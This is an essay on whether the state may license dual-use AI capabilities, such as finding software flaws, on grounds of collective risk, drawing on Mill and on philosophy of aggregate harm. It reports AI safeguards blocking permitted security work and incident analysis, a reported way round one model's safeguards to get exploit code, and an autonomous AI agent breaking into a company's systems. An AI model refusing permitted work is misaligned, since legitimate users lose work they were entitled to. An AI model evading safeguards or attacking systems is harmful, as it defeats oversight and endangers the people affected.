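# Collective Risk as a Reason to License Dual-Use AI

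## Licences, dual-use capabilities and the argument from collective risk

A licence for artificial intelligence (AI) is state permission that a person or company needs before building, releasing or using certain AI systems. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed such licences chiefly for capabilities that most people would use for good purposes but a few could use to do harm, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological agents. The proposals raise a problem of fairness, because most of the people who would need a licence would never hurt anyone.

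A security researcher who works alone and only repairs software might find a flaw in a widely used program and want to know how serious it is. She asks an AI model to write an attack that exploits the flaw and to try it on a copy of the program on her own computer. The model refuses, although nobody suspects her of anything, because other people might misuse the same answer and the model's developer cannot easily tell her request from theirs.

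Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, blocks most cybersecurity work on its generally available models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that let a security team find and repair a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. According to the program's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, any customer may still look for flaws in their own source code and patch known ones, but the safeguards may interrupt the analysis of malicious software or a test of whether an attack works. The safeguards sometimes stop permitted work too. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. The tool found one that a single line of code would fix, and then the safeguards halted the work. By Anthropic's description, that request should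 have gone through, and the company says it is still trying to reduce such false alarms.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to feed the attacker's commands into an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that this model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face added that it did not mean the episode as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

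In all these cases the gatekeeper is a private company. Researchers who apply to Anthropic for wider access must prove their identity, describe their work, vouch for their security controls and, by default, let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw that access. Researchers who apply as individuals can reach only one of the three tiers, and Anthropic reviews applicants for the most restricted tier together with the US government. This process has most of the features of a licence but is not backed by law. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away may go to another supplier, as Hugging Face did, whereas a state licensing requirement would make that unlawful. Some critics want public oversight. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects to leaving a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws to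 the judgment of its creators alone, but it proposes independent audits, disclosure and funded access for outside researchers, which fall short of a licence.

### What a licence is

A licence consists of a general prohibition, an application, conditions, inspection and the power of withdrawal. With medicines, for example, the law forbids everyone to sell a new drug without approval, so its maker has to apply, with evidence from trials. The regulator may refuse, or may approve the drug on conditions, such as a warning label. Inspectors visit the factory afterwards, and the regulator can withdraw its approval if the drug proves worse than expected from the trials.

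Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, similarly define a regulatory permit as an administrative agency's discretionary permission, given under a statute and subject to court review, to do something the statute otherwise forbids. They place permits on a scale from exemption, where nobody needs permission, to prohibition, where nobody can get it. General permits, towards the lenient end, allow anyone who fits a published description to go ahead unless the agency objects. Specific permits, towards the strict end, require the agency to study the facts and grant permission to one applicant at a time. Most proposals to license AI involve specific permits. The original 2014 version of *The Permit Power Revisited* replied to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had objected to combining a blanket prohibition with official discretion to lift it, calling this an "enormous power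 in the state".

The alternatives to a licence differ in what they ask of a harmless person, and when.

| Instrument | What a harmless person must do before starting | When the state steps in | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Obtain permission, which the authority may refuse | Before the activity, and again through inspection | Selling a new medicine |
| Ban | Nothing helps; nobody may start | Before the activity | Leaded petrol for cars |
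| Registration | Give the authority a name and some details, then go ahead | Before the activity, with no power to turn away a proper filing | Registering a hobby drone |
| Safety standard | Meet a published requirement, without asking leave | On finding a breach | Seat belts in new cars |
| Disclosure | Publish or report certain facts | On finding a false or missing statement | Nutrition labels on food |
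| Liability | Nothing | After harm, when a court orders payment | A driver who injures a cyclist |

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) adds auditing, in which an examiner checks a firm's systems or practices against a set of criteria. These instruments can also be combined. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment licence that a developer would win and keep by meeting a set of safety standards.

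Official labels don't reliably show whether a scheme is a licence. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to "register", but they must also undergo security assessments, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues count the programme among the precedents for licensing. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines "license" to include registrations, certificates, charters and every other form of agency permission. In the narrower sense, a licence is distinct because an official can refuse it before the activity begins.

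### Dual-use capabilities, frontier models and open weights

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, often through a single output. During the dispute over American release controls in June 2026, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon was mainly worried about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable that got it to write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams use these programs to understand and repair flaws, but an attacker can use the same program as a starting point for an attack. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that the prompts supported defensive work.

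The harmful use can be hard to remove because it draws on the same skill as the useful one. For example, Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex code. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners.

This worry arose in biology before it arose in AI. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 a scientist's announcement of a life form "out of a computer" led to a congressional hearing and to fears that amateurs would soon make bioweapons. The predicted disasters did not happen. Guha and colleagues also cite a chemical case involving AI, in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

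That system was small and specialised, so a dual-use capability does not have to come from a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Anderljung and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The broader definition is a better starting point for asking whether anyone should need a licence for a frontier model, because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous.

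An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so Hugging Face could run it without a supplier's consent. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. For a licensing authority, releasing the weights therefore differs from opening a commercial service, which the developer can later restrict or shut down.

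Regulators could require a licence at several stages. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes between assembling large computing clusters, training a model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The researcher in the opening example owns no data centre and trains no models. Licensing would affect her either directly, if users had to apply for a licence, or indirectly, if the developer's licence restricted whom it could serve.

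### How the proposal reached AI

Licensing entered American debate about AI in 2023. At a Senate hearing in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a new agency to license the development of advanced AI systems. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) describes the proposals that followed. Senator Lindsey Graham said he favoured "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", and joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in proposing a commission with licensing powers over the dominant technology platforms. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then published a framework that included licences for advanced or high-risk models. Stanford HAI doubted that licensing would be simple, since a regulator would first need criteria for judging models and staff able to apply them. Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them employees of the companies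 that would need the licences, set out the idea at length in a July paper. They pointed to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where firms already need permission. They proposed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, but only for the riskiest activities and only where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was yet warranted or feasible.

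As of December 2026, American federal law still requires no such licence. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument for licensing dual-use AI that is relevant to the researcher's case starts from collective risk, a risk to many people that nobody can trace in advance to one identifiable wrongdoer. The argument has seven premises. If all of them hold for a capability, it follows that the state may require a licence for it, not that it must. If any premise fails, collective risk does not justify licensing that capability, though something else might.

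1. *The capability creates a serious collective risk.* It has to add something to what people could already do, and the added danger has to be grave. Otherwise a licence has nothing to reduce, and the police and courts can deal with the occasional attacker as they do now.

2. *The state may restrict people who would not themselves do harm in order to reduce that risk.* The researcher would probably attack the argument here. If she is right, the state may act only against people who attack, prepare to attack or carelessly help attackers. A larger danger would not change that.

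3. *The freedom that the licence restricts is not strong enough to forbid this.* Building a tool, publishing it and using it are different freedoms, and some may have more protection than others. The premise can therefore fail in part. A state might have to leave publication alone and still be entitled to license a commercial service.

4. *The risk exceeds what may be imposed on people who have not accepted it.* Drivers expose pedestrians to some danger every day without asking them. If the danger from an AI capability is no worse than that, or if the people exposed to it have agreed to bear it, they cannot demand that others give up a freedom to make it smaller.

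5. *Permission in advance achieves what remedies afterwards cannot.* Suppose that the prospect of damages or prison would hold the risk down just as well. The danger would still call for law, but the researcher could start work without asking anyone and answer later for what she did.

6. *The licence fits the risk and would work.* A licence may cover the wrong activity, or cover the right one while attackers obtain equivalent models elsewhere. Then the state has to redesign it. If no design would do better, the licence burdens harmless people and protects nobody.

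7. *Whoever issues the licence has the authority to do so and follows a fair procedure.* An official who acts without legal power, or who gives no reasons and allows no appeal, wrongs an applicant even when the refusal is correct on the facts. The cure is a different issuer or a better procedure, and the need for some licence may be as strong as before.

The case for licensing can differ from one capability to the next. Finding software flaws and designing pathogens endanger different people, and different harmless users would have to apply for a licence, so a state that has justified licensing one capability has not yet justified licensing the other. The case also depends on what the licence covers. An argument that justifies requiring a licence to release a model's weights may be too weak to justify requiring one from everyone who wants to use the model.

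## Harms to many that no single user causes

The argument for licensing starts from the premise that a capability creates a serious collective risk. Such a risk can arise in three ways: many harmless acts can add up to harm, a few dangerous people can hide among many harmless ones, or firms can depend on the same thing and fail together. Evidence that AI creates one kind of risk is often not evidence that it creates the others.

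### Accumulative harm

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called a harm accumulative when many people cause it and no single person's act would have been enough. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, uses the example of car exhaust, which can make the air unhealthy when it comes from many cars, although no single car emits enough to hurt anyone. Some pollutants fit this definition less well. Meylan-Stevenson (2025), in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, points out that fine particles and benzene do harm at any concentration, whereas low levels of nitrogen dioxide become harmful only when other emissions push the total past a safe threshold.

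Accumulative harm is a problem for the view that the law should protect people's rights. A right normally corresponds to a duty that a particular person owes to the right's holder. If no driver's exhaust would hurt a resident by itself, it is hard to say which driver has failed in a duty to her. Kernohan argues that the main theories of rights cannot solve this problem, whether they treat a right as control over someone else's duty, as H. L. A. Hart did, or as the protection of an important interest, as David Lyons and Joseph Raz did. He concludes that pollution law should aim to prevent harm to people's interests, whether or not anyone has violated their rights.

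Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, calls a harm "essentially aggregative" when people who are not coordinating produce an outcome worse than the sum of the wrongful harm in their separate acts. In one example, twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release another and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they form a gas that kills six people. The twenty could prevent the deaths by stopping, and a principle drawn from the philosopher Derek Parfit would put the duty on them alone. Kahn objects that this is unfair to the twenty, who have done nothing the others have not, and that the solution is fragile because just one of them could bring the gas back by continuing.

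Kahn thinks governments usually handle such problems better than private conscience does. A government can spread the burden, get more people to comply, and settle on one rule where several would work. But Kahn rejects a ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds up to harm. Such a ban would stop any affluent person from moving into a working-class neighbourhood, because too many such moves drive out the people who live there. The case for restraint depends on whether the harm is likely in the circumstances and whether restraint could still prevent it.

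#### The dispute over whether one act matters

Suppose a town's air stays safe with up to 10,000 cars a day, but any larger number makes 500 people ill. On a day with 12,000 cars, the same people would have fallen ill if any one driver had stayed at home. This is a problem for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, since it seems unable to condemn any of the drivers.

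Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that people rarely know the total in advance. If every total from 8,001 to 13,000 cars is equally likely, the chance that it is exactly 10,001 is one in 5,000. In that case, any one driver could have kept all 500 people well by staying at home. Each driver's expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its chance, is therefore 500 divided by 5,000, or a tenth of an illness.

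Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would cause 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken, whatever the crate size. Kagan accepts that the argument fails when the customer knows the total. Someone who is certain that 66 other people will buy chickens today can buy the 67th without affecting any order. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the expected effect is unreliable in ordinary cases too. Real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which can absorb one customer's choice and make its expected effect far smaller than the average effect.

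Some cases seem to have no threshold. In one example, a torture machine has a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. Together the switches cause agony, yet nobody who flips one seems to make the pain worse. Kagan denies that such a case is possible. The victim would say he is not in pain with no switches on and that he is in pain with all of them on, so his answer must change at some switch, and that switch makes a difference he can feel.

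The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that this argument was too hasty. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with Nefsky and explains how there could be a series in which no single step is felt. One shade of paint can look the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, although the first and third look different. Pain might work the same way. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, partly agrees with both sides, arguing that the best theories of vagueness imply that a threshold always exists, but that a person might cross it without anybody feeling the change. The blog essay *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist, arguing that the expected harm is much the same whether many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot.

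Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, agrees with Kagan that an individual needs a reason to act that is connected to the outcome. In one example, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives every man about one extra drop. Nefsky thinks a pint can help relieve their thirst even if no single pint changes any man's level of suffering.

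The first premise of the licensing argument does not depend on which side of this dispute is right, because both accept that the acts together do serious harm. They disagree about why each person has a reason to refrain, and that disagreement matters more when the state has to explain to one harmless person why she must give something up.

In some AI cases, the small contributions are easy to measure. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check 50 reports of flaws a week, and AI tools lead 300 well-meaning researchers to send one report each week. Every report is useful by itself, but the queue grows by 250 a week. After four weeks it holds 1,000 reports, or twenty weeks' work, and an urgent warning that goes to the back may wait five months. Each report beyond the fiftieth adds a fiftieth of a week's work to the queue, so we can see that it has an effect without a theory of vagueness.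 Other cumulative effects, such as a decline in how far people can trust what they read online, are much harder to divide into individual contributions.

### Population misuse risk

Now suppose that a million people use a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. One user in 100,000 is malicious, and each malicious user has a 1% chance of succeeding. For a user picked at random, the chance of causing a disaster is 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one in ten million. The chance that at least one of the million users causes a disaster is

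1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The chance of disaster rises with the number of users. If the proportions stay the same, it is about one in 10,000 with a thousand users and about 63% with ten million. A model that a developer could release to a small group with little danger could therefore be very dangerous to release to the general public.

The developer assigns each user a risk of one in ten million because it cannot tell which users are dangerous. In fact, about ten of them pose a 1% risk each, and the other 999,990 pose none. Car exhaust is different because every driver emits some of the gas that makes people ill. A security researcher who tests an exploit on her own computer adds nothing to the danger unless she publishes the exploit or somebody steals it.

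The first premise counts only the danger that the capability adds. If each of the ten would have had a 0.7% chance of success without the model, the chance of disaster would already have been about 6.8%, and the model adds less than three percentage points to reach 9.5%. The share of malicious users matters just as much, and nobody has a good estimate of it. If one user in a million is malicious, the chance of disaster falls to about 1%. If one in 10,000 is, it rises to about 63%. The example shows how an almost entirely harmless population can pose a serious danger, but not that any real model creates one.

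The chance of at least one success is the right measure of risk when a single success would be a catastrophe, as with a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Most cyberattacks do less damage, and their victims can often recover, so a better measure for them is how many will succeed and how much harm each will do.

### Systemic harm

Systemic harm comes from the connections between people, firms or machines. Suppose that 100 firms rely on AI for an essential task, and that each firm's system fails on 1% of days. On average, one firm is down each day. If the firms use unrelated systems, five or more fail together on about one day in 290, and ten or more on fewer than one day in ten million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, all 100 firms are down together on one day in 100.

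| | Unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms down | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm is down | about 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are down | practically zero | 1% |

The expected loss is the same in both columns only if a hundred failures on one day do a hundred times the damage of one. Often they do more. When one bank's payment system stops, its customers can pay through another bank, but not if every bank's system has stopped. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared model causes about fifty times as much expected damage as the unrelated systems.

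An individual firm has little reason to avoid sharing a model with other firms, because it is down on 1% of days either way. The shared model might even be more reliable. If it failed on only 0.5% of days, each firm that adopted it would halve its own risk, and the average number of failures would also halve. But all the firms would fail together about one day in 200, which would almost never happen if they used separate models.

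Shared dependence of this sort already exists outside AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent out a faulty update. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares current AI rules with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators at that time focused on the soundness of each bank, and built up tools for dangers shared by many banks only after the crisis. Mehta argues that AI governance is still at the earlier stage because companies and officials mostly examine one model or release at a time. For example, a trick that gets round one laboratory's safeguards might work on similar systems elsewhere before any laboratory has finished its own review.

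The boundary with accumulative harm isn't sharp. Kahn treats systemic risk in financial markets as a case where small acts add up and no single one makes the outcome noticeably worse. A practical test is what would reduce the harm. Having fewer cars would make the air cleaner, whereas the hundred firms would be safer if they used different models, even if they used AI as much as before.

### AI risks under the three structures

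One AI capability can create more than one kind of risk, as the ability to find software flaws does.

| AI risk | Structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reports of flaws overwhelm the people who repair software | Accumulative harm | Each report helps, but the total exceeds what maintainers can handle |
| Machine-written text makes online information less reliable | Accumulative harm | One article changes little, and millions change what readers can trust |
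| Someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon | Population misuse risk | Nearly all users are harmless, and one success is enough |
| Criminals use a model to break into networks | Population misuse risk | A small share of users does the damage, though usually not in one catastrophe |
| Many firms rely on a model with the same defect | Systemic harm | The defect can stop them all at once |
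| A trick that defeats one model's safeguards also works on others | Systemic harm and population misuse risk | One discovery opens several models to the few people who would abuse them |

Official documents classify these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Systemic risks are broad effects on society, such as those on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. A fault in a model that a hundred firms share would probably count as a malfunction.

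The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) defines systemic risk much more broadly. The risk must come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in the Act's preamble include help with weapons development and offensive cyber capabilities. An attack by one person with a model's help can therefore count as a systemic risk under the Act, although Bengio's report would class it as malicious use. In the EU, the systemic risk label brings extra duties for developers.

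"Systemic risk" from AI may refer to a terrorist, a technical fault or a change in the labour market. Anyone arguing for licensing has to specify which they mean, because limiting who may use a model could stop the terrorist but do nothing about a hundred firms whose systems share the model's defects.

### Evidence on software flaws

The evidence is strongest for software. The French technology site Clubic reported that security databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

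Because the share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, the number exploited has grown roughly in step with the number found. 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws, while the same share of a total less than half as large would be fewer than 700. This doesn't mean AI has made software twice as dangerous, because the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and an attacker might have found some of them first. The figures also don't measure how many of the attackers used AI.

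AI is finding software flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the entries counted were fixed. Some reports may be too recent to have led to a fix, and the final share could be much higher. Even so, the situation resembles that of the overloaded volunteers in the earlier example, and it arose from work meant to make software safer.

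The autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an attacker can turn AI against a real company. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, concludes that criminal misuse, false information and risks to critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It adds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

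There is good evidence that cyber capabilities pose a collective risk, part of which is accumulative. It is still unclear how much of the misuse would disappear without frontier models, and defenders are using the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

### Evidence on biology

Evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons has to be indirect, because testing this directly would be unethical. Researchers instead run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, on tasks that are safe in themselves but resemble parts of the dangerous work.

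Two 2026 studies of whether AI helps novices with biology point in different directions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered difficult biology questions at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on practical tasks in a laboratory. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, against about 7% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from a modest loss to more than a doubling.

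The two results are compatible because a person can know the right answer and still fail at laboratory work, where much of the skill comes from practice. The laboratory trial also had few complete successes in either group, so it could have missed a real effect. It tested models from the middle of 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. The result gives some reassurance about those older models but little about current ones.

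A 1.4-fold increase is close to the earlier example, in which a model raised each attacker's chance of success from 0.7% to 1% and the overall chance of disaster by less than three percentage points. That would still be an enormous risk if the disaster were a pandemic. But the novices in the trial did safe tasks, and nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for an attack, or how many people would attempt one. The case for a serious biological risk therefore depends more on how bad the outcome would be than on measurements of its probability.

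### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). That week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that many people wondered whether AI was involved. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

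A run of failures can happen by coincidence, even if it looks like systemic harm. Among the hundred firms with unrelated systems, three or more are down together on about 8% of days. The United States has far more than a hundred organisations whose failure would make the news. Journalists are also more likely to report an outage after a few others have attracted attention. To show a systemic cause, investigators would need to find something the failures had in common, such as a supplier, a piece of software or a change several organisations made at the same time.

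AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the outages, the NSA's. It has found so many flaws that organisations are hurrying to install repairs, and a hurried repair can itself break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. That does not explain the other outages.

The NSA's outage also shows why asking whether AI caused a harm can be too simple. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that harm from AI usually comes from the way models, people and organisations interact. It compares this to Hurricane Katrina, after which the broken levee got most of the attention and the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weak public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. In the NSA's case, slower patching might have avoided the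 outage but left the agency open to attack for longer. A limit on tools that find flaws might have reduced the rush to patch, but left more flaws for attackers to discover.

The outages are weak evidence for licensing AI, but they show that systemic harm may be hard to establish even after it has happened. This is a problem for any regulator who has to judge it beforehand.

### Societal harm and the stretching of "systemic"

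Some harms seem to fall on a society as a whole. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, illustrates this with a facial-recognition system that makes more mistakes about people of colour. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers an individual harm, and the harms to everyone in that position add up to a collective harm. Smuha thinks there is also a societal harm, because everybody, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. Targeted political manipulation can damage democracy in a similar way, and officials who rely on software they cannot check can weaken the rule of law.

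Smuha gives three reasons why private lawsuits may not deal with such harms. In what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, people often don't know, or cannot prove, that an AI system has affected them. In the threshold problem, each person's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. In the egocentrism problem, people consent to something for their own benefit, such as giving up their data for a free service, even though it also harms others who never agreed. Smuha compares these harms to pollution and proposes remedies modelled on environmental law, including public monitoring and a right to challenge harmful uses without proof of personal injury.

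Almost any large change can be described as a harm to society. Cars emptied town centres, television changed elections, and supermarkets put small shops out of business. If each of these would have been a reason to require permission in advance, the first premise excludes very little. Smuha's definition guards against this by counting only a *wrongful* setback to an interest. But people disagree about which social changes are wrongful, so an official who could refuse a licence on that ground would be deciding a political question and calling it risk assessment.

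Anyone who claims a systemic harm should therefore be able to say who would lose what, through which connection, and compared with what would have happened otherwise, before we accept that the premise holds. The case of the hundred firms with one model easily meets that standard. Election manipulation meets it in part. The route from personal data to targeted messages to votes is clear enough, but the number of votes that change is disputed. Job losses can be severe, and the *International AI Safety Report* has reason to include them, but people regularly lose their jobs to new products and competitors without anyone having wronged them. A government may respond with retraining or income support, but it would need a further argument to treat the losses as a reason for licensing the model.

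The Knight Institute's essay uses a different argument to reach a narrower position. It recommends that companies deploying AI assess the risks of particular uses but not be required to assess systemic risks, and it warns that individual developers often cannot see how different products and uses interact. For example, a hospital can test whether a model misreads scans but cannot tell how many other hospitals depend on the same model. A public authority could find out by asking them.

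## May the state restrict people who would harm nobody?

The researcher who tests an exploit on her own computer would object to the second premise, that the state may restrict harmless people to reduce a collective risk. Her objection draws on the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the state may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill did not think that preventing harm always justified coercion. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession harms the competitors who lose out, for example, but he thought society was better off letting people compete.

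### Two readings of the harm principle

Mill's wording leaves unclear whose conduct the state may restrict. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings. The harm-causation reading, which the philosopher D. G. Brown proposed in 1972, allows the state to restrict conduct only if that conduct causes harm to others. The harm-prevention reading, which David Lyons defended, allows the state to restrict any conduct if the restriction prevents harm, even harm that somebody else would cause. Lyons relied on passages where Mill lets the state compel people to testify in court or carry out an easy rescue, even though a person who walks past a drowning swimmer has not, in the ordinary sense, caused the drowning.

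Mark Tunick has recently defended a narrow version of the harm-causation reading, in which the state may restrict only the proximate cause of a harm, meaning roughly the last person who freely chose to bring it about. His main evidence is Mill's opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s, which restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of sexually transmitted disease. Mill objected that the clients, not the women, passed the infection on to innocent people. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill objected to singling the women out. He told a Royal Commission that if the state examined anyone, it should examine the men as well. He also wanted the law to pursue people who receive stolen goods, even though they do not steal, because professional thieves could not exist without them. The paper adds that these passages also fit a middle reading, in which the state may restrict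 anyone whose conduct is part of the chain of events leading to harm.

On Tunick's reading, the state may not restrict the researcher. It probably may not restrict the model's developer either, because any attack using the released model depends on a criminal's free choice. The middle reading allows the state to restrict the developer, whose release of the model is one of the events that lead to the attack, but not the researcher, whose test leads to no harm. Only the harm-prevention reading seems to allow the state to restrict the researcher.

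Even there, the case for restricting her is indirect. In the earlier example of a million users, refusing any one harmless person would not change the chance of disaster. That chance falls only if everyone has to apply, so that an authority can look for the ten dangerous users.

A defender of the harm-causation reading can also apply it to general rules instead of single acts. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* accepts that a law may need to forbid every act of a type that tends to cause harm, even though some of those acts are harmless. Whether such a law is justified then depends largely on how it describes the type. Getting an AI model to write working exploits tends to cause some harm, but testing an exploit on one's own computer does not. A state that chooses the broader description owes the researcher a reason, and the best one available is that nobody can reliably tell the two activities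 apart. That reason would no longer hold if a developer found a way to confirm that her exploit never left her machine.

Accumulative harm, in Feinberg's sense, is less of a problem. When 300 researchers together send more reports than a team of volunteers can read, each causes part of the delay, so the state can restrict them on either reading.

### Mill on poisons

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a dual-use product, poison. He points out that people buy it for useful purposes as well as for murder, and that the state cannot restrict murderers' purchases without restricting everybody else's. He accepts that governments may take precautions against crime, but he thinks officials can abuse a power to prevent crime far more easily than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He then judges several kinds of precaution, most of which have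 a rough equivalent for AI.

| Measure | Mill's judgment | Rough equivalent for a dual-use model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label on poison | Acceptable | Notice of what the model can do |
| Register of buyers and their purposes | Acceptable | Identity check and a log of use |
| Medical certificate for every purchase | Too great a burden on legitimate buyers | Official approval of each user |
| Special penalties for someone already convicted of drunken violence | Acceptable | Restrictions on people convicted of computer crime |
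| Licence to keep a public house | Acceptable, and the state may withdraw it | Licence for a company that sells access |
| Fewer public houses, to reduce temptation | Unacceptable | Fewer suppliers, to make the model harder to get |
| Exclusion from a profession for lack of qualifications | Too dangerous a power for governments | Access only for people with approved credentials |

The register is the most instructive of these. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the type and amount of poison, and would ask what it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a witness. People could still buy poison for honest purposes, but anyone planning a murder would know that the police could trace the sale. Mill rejected requiring a medical certificate for every sale because that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive"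 to obtain for legitimate uses.

An identity check with a log of use works like Mill's register. The researcher has to say who she is and what she is doing, but she can start the same day, and no official decides whether her reasons are good enough. A licence for each user works like the certificate. Mill's reasoning therefore favours identity checks, and anyone who proposes licences has to explain why a register would not be enough.

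A register works through the fear of getting caught. That fear may deter a thief who hopes to spend the money, but not an attacker who expects to die or who lives in a country that will never extradite him. A register also works badly for open-weight models. The developer can record who downloads the model, but anyone who has a copy can share it without a record.

However, a log of someone's questions to an AI model is more intrusive than a record that she bought arsenic. A security researcher's log might describe weaknesses in her clients' systems and flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would make it valuable to thieves. Mill thought his register would hardly hinder an honest buyer, but a detailed log might. Even an identity check therefore needs limits on what the company stores and for how long.

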